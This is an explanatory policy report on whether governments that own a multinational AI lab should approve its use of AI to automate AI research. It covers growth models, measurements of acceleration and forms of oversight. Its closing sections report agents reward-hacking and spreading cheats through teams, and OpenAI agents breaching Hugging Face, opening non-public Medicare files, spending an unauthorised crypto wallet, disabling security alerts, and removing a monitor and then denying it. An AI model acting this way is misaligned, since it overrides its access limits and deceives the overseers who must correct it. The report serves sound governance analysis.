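# Whether member states should approve a multinational lab's use of AI to automate its own AI research

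## The decision and who could take it

A multinational AI lab would be a single organisation that several governments own and oversee to train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. No such lab exists as of December 2026. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the leading models. Several groups of researchers have drawn up plans for a shared lab, and cost is a large part of their case. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, written for mid-sized economies outside the two leading countries, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They expected that one frontier model might cost several billion dollars to develop by 2028, and doubted that any mid-sized country could sustain that spending alone.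 A group of countries could perhaps do so by pooling their computing power, researchers and data.

Governments that funded such a lab would have to decide how much of it to run themselves. In jointly owned organisations, the owners usually reserve a short list of decisions, typically the budget, the choice of director and the admission of new members. Management, meaning the director and staff, needs a vote or the consent of the member states to take these reserved decisions, but decides everything else. How long the list should be is disputed. The research organisation Forethought prefers a short one. The core proposal in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's set of papers on a government-run project to build human-level AI, gives countries other than the United States a say over relatively few decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, partly to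 avoid excessive bureaucracy. Another note in the series argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous AI capabilities, and singles out the ability to do AI research.

The question here is whether that ability belongs on the list. If the director wants to use the lab's strongest models as researchers on its own AI development, must the member states approve first, or can the director begin without them? The same question applies to similar programmes, such as large teams of AI agents (systems that pursue long tasks on their own, using software tools) working with little human review.

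All of this is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab that trained it, whether or not the lab releases it. A lab could automate a great deal of its research without selling anything, and a rule that takes effect only when a model goes on the market would miss this. Companies already treat internal deployment as a step they can delay. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

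### From routine tool use to self-improvement

"Using AI for AI research" can mean anything from asking a chatbot to tidy a paragraph to letting a model use a data centre unsupervised. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, breaks the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's contribution to each, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement). The table shows roughly where five example activities fall on that scale.

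| Point on the range | Example | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tool use | A researcher designs an experiment, has a model write the code, and reads the code before running it | 2, "assists" |
| Upper end of routine tool use | An agent builds most of a new test for models; a researcher makes the choices and joins the pieces | 3, "collaborates" |
| Border zone | An agent watches a training run, finds a fault and prepares a repair; an engineer approves it | 4, "leads" |
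| Automated AI research | Models pick the next experiments, run them and interpret the results; people read summaries | 4 to 5 |
| Full recursive self-improvement | A model designs and trains its successor, and no person takes part | 5 on every task that matters |

In routine tool use, staff give AI bounded tasks, such as writing code, but choose the research and check the results themselves. AI research is automated when the models themselves choose, run and interpret experiments meant to improve AI models, and people supervise only broadly, if at all. The distinction depends more on which work the AI does than on how much. Epoch AI rates each task separately, so a lab could score 5 on keeping its computers running but 2 on deciding what to study, and people would still be directing its research.

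Recursive self-improvement, the most extreme form of this automation, remains hypothetical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. The Straits Times reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated on November 30, 2026 that models cannot yet do this without human intervention and understanding, but thought they could become capable of it "in the near future".

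The leading companies, though, have already passed the early stages of this automation. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's production software, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At OpenAI, the typical researcher drew more than 50 times as much output from the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. These figures don't establish whether people or AI direct the research, since a model can write all the code for an experiment that a person conceived. Nor does a fiftyfold rise in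 text need to bring an equal rise in useful research.

Anthropic's own automation index is more relevant because it uses Epoch AI's scale. By that index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the other details. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. Because the company's model was grading its own contribution, the exact percentage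 deserves some caution. Still, the results fit the code figures, with practice at a leading lab in the middle of the range and moving up.

That makes the reserved decision hard to write. If the member states had to approve every use of AI in AI research, the lab could hardly operate. If they had to approve only full recursive self-improvement, management would be free to do everything short of it, and the consequences might come first. Epoch AI pointed out that a runaway acceleration could start well before full automation, because partial automation already helps so much. A workable threshold has to fall somewhere in between, where no obvious event marks the crossing. A new member joins on a particular date, but a rise from under 1% to 26% can happen one task at a time, with no moment when anyone would think to call a vote.

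### Why governments might want the decision, and why they might not

One reason for political approval is the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1964, in a passage that *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses. Something much milder may have begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI help. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. If a lab's decision can shift the balance of economic and military power, or outrun the available safety methods, it affects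 people far outside the lab, who can vote out a government but cannot remove a lab director.

The other reason is weakened oversight, which would be a concern even if research went no faster. Agents now pass dozens of tasks on to other agents, and the danger, as Wheatley (2026) explained in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that AI gradually comes to make the consequential choices, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026. Its after-the-fact monitoring already flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which only the top 50 or so go to human reviewers, 凤凰网 reported. A missed error spoils one product in most work, but in AI research it may pass into the next model, which then helps to build the one after. AI might also improve oversight by checking more work than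 people could, so how much control a lab loses through automation is an open empirical question.

One objection to requiring member states' approval is that it would cause delay. A council of governments that met every six months would have met about once while Claude's share of leading work at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26%. Research plans change weekly, and a lab that needed a new vote for each change would spend much of its time waiting. This objection is strongest against approving projects one at a time and fairly weak against approving a whole programme once, on stated conditions.

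Governments may also lack the expertise. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic with unusual access, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence could be read in several ways and left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers quite uncertain. Ministers would do no better with the same evidence. But if the specialists cannot settle how large the risk is, the remaining decision is how much risk to accept on the public's behalf, and technical training gives no one a special right to make it.

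Another objection to withholding approval is that rivals may not wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for a slower pace of AI development but rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A multinational lab would feel this pressure more than most, since it would probably start from behind. Abecassis and colleagues warned that the gap between leading states and the rest could widen dramatically as models speed up their own development. A lab founded to close that gap might lose its reason to exist if its owners forbade the method its competitors were using. The strength of this objection depends on whether those competitors face limits of their own.

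The last difficulty is that a government able to block something the others badly want can demand concessions in return for its approval. A member that had failed to win the lab's next data centre might suddenly raise doubts about the safety of automated research, and its partners could not easily tell whether the doubts were real. Letting two thirds of the members decide would stop any small state from blocking approval alone, but a large state with a few allies could still do so.

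### "Explicit human approval": the Beijing statement

The demand that people approve AI self-improvement goes back at least to March 2024, when scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their non-binding statement had 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Among them were the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and people from the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance.

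IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines. The first, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", is that no AI may have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have given "explicit human approval and assistance". The same line applies to building other AI systems that are at least as capable, so it would also cover a model that trains a different, better model.

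The Beijing statement sets a condition on self-improvement rather than banning it, although the organisers' own announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), described the scientists as advocating a prohibition on developing systems that can autonomously improve. The condition has two parts, approval and assistance. Someone who only signs a form has approved but hardly assisted, so on a strict reading full recursive self-improvement would cross the line even with permission. The approval need only be "human", so an engineer at the lab could give it. On that reading, the present practice at Anthropic or Google, where staff direct and approve the models' work, is permitted. The signatories did want governments involved, through domestic registration of large models and training runs and through international agreements, but they did not write that a government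 must approve each step of self-improvement. Anyone who cites the statement in support of a vote by member states has to add that requirement.

### Four forms of control

If human approval could mean approval by an engineer or by a minister, a lab's founders have to choose which to require. Their options go beyond giving member states a vote or giving them no say.

Under the lightest option, notice, management tells the member states what it is doing or about to do, but they cannot stop it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a voluntary version addressed to the public, in which the company publishes how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Registration of the kind the Beijing signatories proposed would make notice compulsory, though they also wanted governments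 to have some control over dangerous models. Notice causes almost no delay, because the work continues even when the governments disagree about what they have learned.

Under expert approval, a body of specialists examines the evidence and can refuse permission. The IDAIS scientists moved toward this approach at their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set at the Beijing meeting, which puts the burden of proof on the lab. Specialists can meet at short notice and read the technical files themselves. They are less well placed to decide when the safety evidence is ambiguous and the dispute is about how much risk a lead over rivals is worth.

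A vote of member states is the fullest form of reserved decision. It gives the choice to people who answer to the public, but it also brings delay and bargaining. How the vote works depends on the default. If no majority forms, the programme does not start, unless the founders have specified that silence after a set number of days counts as consent. That rule would make the vote closer to notice with a chance to object.

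Under a standing limit, by contrast, nobody judges individual projects. The founders set a rule in advance, and it applies to every model. Anthropic adopted one for itself in November 2026, a waiting period of 14 days before it may use a new frontier model to help build later ones. A lab's founders could also cap the computing power it may spend on AI research. No member state can block a single project to extract concessions under such a rule, and if the governments deadlock, the limit stays where it was. The drawback is rigidity, since a 14-day wait applies whether the new model looks harmless or alarming. Somebody also has to choose the number and revise it as models improve. Member states could reserve that choice for themselves and leave decisions about projects within the limit to the director.

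## How far AI research by AI speeds itself up

Many technologies help to improve themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, an early office photocopier, which technically started a feedback loop in photocopier research that died out almost instantly. So the fact that AI helps with AI research does not alone give governments much reason to vote on it. They have a much better reason if each improvement brings the next one sooner, because a director who automated the lab's research would then be starting a process that accelerates on its own.

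### A growth model of the feedback loop

Economists describe research of any kind with a short equation, and several groups have applied it to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, roughly the amount of useful work that a lab gets from a given stock of computers, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the speed of improvement as

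dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is just a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If it is lower, twice the effort gives less than that, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become as the easy ones run out. AI labs have already used up some easy gains, such as deleting duplicated text from their training data.

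In the simplest case, AI models do all the research and the lab's stock of computers stays the same. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, since better software gets more research out of the same machines. Putting A in place of R, and dividing by A to get a percentage growth rate, gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If β is larger, growth slows, even though AI does all the research and the software keeps improving.

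If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 0.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. The table shows both cases, and the balanced case between them, starting with a first doubling that takes a year.

| With λ = 0.6 | β = 0.4 (accelerates) | β = 0.6 (steady) | β = 0.8 (slows) |
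|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and the two extreme cases get there more than fourteen years apart. But the second doubling differs between them by little more than three months, which ordinary variation in the pace of research could easily hide. A lab's owners might therefore not know which case they were in until the loop was well under way.

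The equation can't hold forever. In the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, and something would stop the growth before then. The model is useful for judging whether the feedback loop sustains itself or fades, but much less useful for predicting where it ends.

### Estimates of the two exponents

Researchers cannot use the history of AI to estimate λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β, usually written r, and check whether it is above 1. In the two unbalanced cases in the table, r is 1.5 and 0.75. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* drew on studies of several kinds of software in which doubling the research effort had generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. It put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

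Newer estimates tend to be slightly higher but are still imprecise. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work by Ho and Whitfill that found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The paper's 22 contributors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, say the finding depends on limited data and stylised assumptions.

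Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, is more cautious, because r combines two kinds of progress in a single number. AI can get more efficient, doing more research per unit of computing power on tasks it can already handle. It can also get more capable, taking on tasks that only people could do before. A lab whose AI improved only in efficiency would still have to wait for its human staff, while one whose AI improved only in capability would have to spread the same computers thinly over more tasks. The loop therefore accelerates only if the returns to both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). The loop took off in 49% of simulations.

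The odds that AI research by AI becomes a self-accelerating loop are about even, much as they were in 2025. Tadepalli traces the uncertainty to how fast AI efficiency improves, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The loop never took off in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it took off in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. A lab that carefully measured its own efficiency gains and shared the results with its owners would settle more of the question than further argument about the model.

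### Bottlenecks

All of this assumes that AI can do the whole job, or soon will be able to. Suppose instead that AI does 80% of the work ten times faster than people did, while the other 20% takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 days for the automated part and 20 for the rest, so the whole project would run only about 3.6 times faster.

Making the AI even faster hardly helps. If it did its 80% of the work a hundred times faster than people, the project would run 4.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster. Increasing the AI's share of the work helps much more. At 95%, the original tenfold speed makes the project 6.9 times faster. The few tasks that people still do, such as deciding what to study or judging whether a result is real, therefore limit the project's speed more than the hours they take would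 suggest.

The arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. A lab loses less if it can work around the slow parts, for example by running many small experiments in place of one carefully chosen one. The main dispute about computing power is how far a lab can do this. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In its baseline model, thinking replaces experiments easily, so a shortage of computers need not stop the loop. An alternative model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. In that case, more thinking is useless without more computing power, and vice versa.

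The two results support opposite conclusions, and Chan and colleagues found no data showing which is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and AI might help them do it better. Training a large model also takes time, currently three months or more. A lab can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much progress this can produce.

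### What the models can do now

Measurement reduces some of this uncertainty. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, records or estimates how long each task takes them, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. In the latest round, published in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on these largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

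The doubling time is more robust than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

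METR also set tasks that require judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is similar to the work that would make up the slow 20% in the bottleneck calculation.

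Tadepalli estimates how much AI speeds up research from its time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, by assuming that a lab has many short tasks and progressively fewer long ones. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over fewer additional tasks than the one before, so a tenfold longer horizon doesn't make research ten times faster.

### The speed-up inside Anthropic

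Only a lab's own records can show how much its research has sped up, and METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have had. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main public measure was an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

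METR's headline figure of a doubled pace applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they are, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

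METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and only that share is a research speed-up in the strict sense. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

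Speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or 2 takes a much larger gain in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve two or three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, and there is no more computing power for experiments than before, researchers have to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the productivity gain needed today at around tenfold.

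Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, a figure that fits so well that it may warrant suspicion. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The 80% share is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had suddenly become more productive would have strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In the paper's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. Allowing for the extra experiments brings AI's share of the acceleration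 below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the compute a lab uses for experiments is a separate part of its budget. If Tadepalli is right, a good part of the speed-up came from how managers allocated computing power, which an owner can control much more easily than a model's ability.

Future progress depends on whether each gain in AI research speeds up the next. Lorica reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in response. Unless someone deliberately slows progress, they all now expect that 2027 will see an AI system so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human team working without AI.

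Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards it as clear that full automation of AI research now looks closer than it did, but the same evidence is less informative about whether progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up with no shortage of computing power counts against economists who expected bottlenecks to slow research immediately, though bottlenecks could still slow it later. That reading seems fair, because a lab automates the easiest tasks first, so reaching a twofold speed-up is weak evidence about whether it can go from twofold to tenfold.

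### The case that capability is not the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that such measurements cover the work that matters. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study the question. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But most tests of recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

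They also hold that the speed at which AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI designed it. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient. In their view, the industry's enthusiasts and people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to stay safe both wrongly assume that a powerful enough AI would overcome every obstacle.

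METR's results support the point about open-ended work, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that they were unsurprising. Chan and colleagues mention some contrary evidence, an automated system that produced its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though only at a conference workshop. A stronger counterargument is that AI research is unusually easy to check. An agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the model improved, and much of the research loop may need nothing more. Even with poor judgement, AI could still speed up research a great deal. In the bottleneck calculation, AI contributes nothing to a fifth of the work, and the project still finishes in little more than a quarter of the time.

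The argument about institutions concerns the world outside the lab, whereas a single lab can reorganise itself in weeks. If its research accelerates while regulators, courts and hospitals change at their usual speed, those institutions will have less time to adapt to each new model. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". Their view is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a world transformed by 2028, but a much weaker reason to leave the decision to a lab director.

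### Which of a lab's decisions change the loop

The growth model also helps to sort a director's decisions. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop by its gain (how much a better model adds to research), its delay (how long that improvement takes to produce a better successor) and the rising difficulty of further progress. Management controls much of the gain and the delay, but nobody controls the difficulty.

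Management decides how much computing power goes to research. In the simple model, with λ = 0.6, halving the stock of computers cuts the growth rate by about a third, so a doubling that took 12 months takes 18. A cap on research compute therefore slows an accelerating loop without stopping the acceleration, unless experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, in which case the cap has a much larger effect. Management also decides which tasks to hand over to AI. Letting models choose experiments or make the final judgment on results removes the slow human work that limits overall speed, and has far more effect than a faster coding assistant. Finally, management decides when a newly trained model may start work on its successor, which sets part of the delay in the loop.

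Most other decisions have little effect on how much AI speeds up AI research. Selling a model to customers does not speed it up, except by bringing in money for computers. Setting a thousand agents to work on protein design does not speed it up either, although an autonomous agent programme of that size may need approval for other reasons. A single experiment, or one engineer's use of a chatbot, is too small to matter.

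Some work is harder to classify as either product work or AI research. A product team that halves the computing power needed to run a model for customers also doubles the number of AI researchers that the lab can run on the same machines. By Tadepalli's estimates, efficiency is the likelier constraint on the loop, so an exemption for "product work" could cover the kind of improvement that matters most.

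Anthropic's experience shows how calling a vote only once the measured research speed-up passes a set figure, such as two, could go wrong. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July 2026 models was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

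Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Member states that owned a lab could insist on seeing everything, but they would still face a range of 1.1 to 2.9 and a director with an interest in the lower end. The computing power given to research, the tasks handed to AI and the date on which researchers start using a new model are easier to establish, because management has to decide them anyway and can record them. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which better estimates of r also require.

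## What large teams of autonomous agents have done

The feedback loop is little reason for governments to vote on a thousand agents that design proteins, but weak oversight could be a reason. If large teams of agents tend to get out of control whatever they are working on, the member states have a stake in every autonomous agent programme, and the decision reserved to them should cover much more than AI research. Labs ran some very large teams in 2026, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about what goes wrong.

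### Runs with hundreds and thousands of agents

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. The company had been training a new internal model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, and they set the model, still in training, to work on all the remaining ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a form a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions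 of dollars.

Staff set only the general direction of this work. They picked the problems and asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. They also used OpenAI's coding agent to pass the best ideas from group to group. But nobody could have followed the work itself, because the agents sent 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, more than eight a second. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a person almost four working years.

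In a smaller run, about 950 of Anthropic's Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that the new system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen on a team with similar unpublished findings, thought that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Outsiders evidently can't tell from an announcement how independently a team of agents worked. If "little human review" is to trigger a vote, the lab has to record which work people reviewed and who reviewed it.

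OpenAI's account mentions no misbehaviour by the 10,000 agents, and the set-up probably helped prevent any. The agents read a stored copy of the internet instead of the live one, and the company says it monitored and isolated them. A proof checker would also have exposed any step an agent had faked, but most research has no equivalent check.

### How cheating spreads through a team

In a less encouraging study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly. Agents that passed the faulty test anyway were cheating by exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a good score, which researchers call reward hacking. Vaid ran 17 experiments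 with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, and registered the designs and predictions beforehand.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid attributed the difference to a single line telling teams that the system would accept any program that passed the tests they could see. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

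Catching the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better, provided they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

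Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

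About 80% of the agents in the study ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline percentages describe that model better than they describe agents in general. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The study is good evidence that cheating can spread, but Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is weak evidence about how often cheating would start in a working lab.

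The most useful result for a multinational lab may be that the habit of cheating mostly faded when a new agent took over. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. New agents started mostly free of the habit because the experiments did not change the models themselves. A lab that automates its AI research loses some of that protection, because the agents' results help to shape the next model. Vaid considers it an important open problem whether an accepted cheat that gets into training data causes lasting harm.

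How often agents cheat also depends heavily on the model. In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-4.1 cheated least often until a cheat appeared in the record, and then it cheated far more often than GPT-5.6 Terra. A lab's owners would therefore learn little from tests of a model that has seen only honest work, and would need results for the exact model in a team. Real work may tempt agents less often than a problem that no honest program can pass.

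Cheating also spoils the evidence governments would base their approval on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of what models can do, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding it in all of them. The argument that AI research is easy to check holds only if the measure of improvement is sound.

### OpenAI's incidents and who learned of them

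By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). OpenAI decides what goes on the list, and its reporting framework is voluntary (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Safety researchers and journalists have sometimes reported incidents before the company did. The table shows six of the better-known cases.

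| What the agents did | When | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Mainly July 8–13 | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 |
| Used a German wiki site as a message board | Earlier in 2026 | OpenAI kept quiet for weeks; the story came out in early September |
| Opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government made it public in late September |
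| Spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that testers had not given them | June 26 | OpenAI found out in September and published the case in October |
| Turned off alerts to OpenAI's security team | October 3 | OpenAI published the case on October 20 |
| Removed a monitor, then denied it | Found on October 6 | OpenAI published the case on October 20 |

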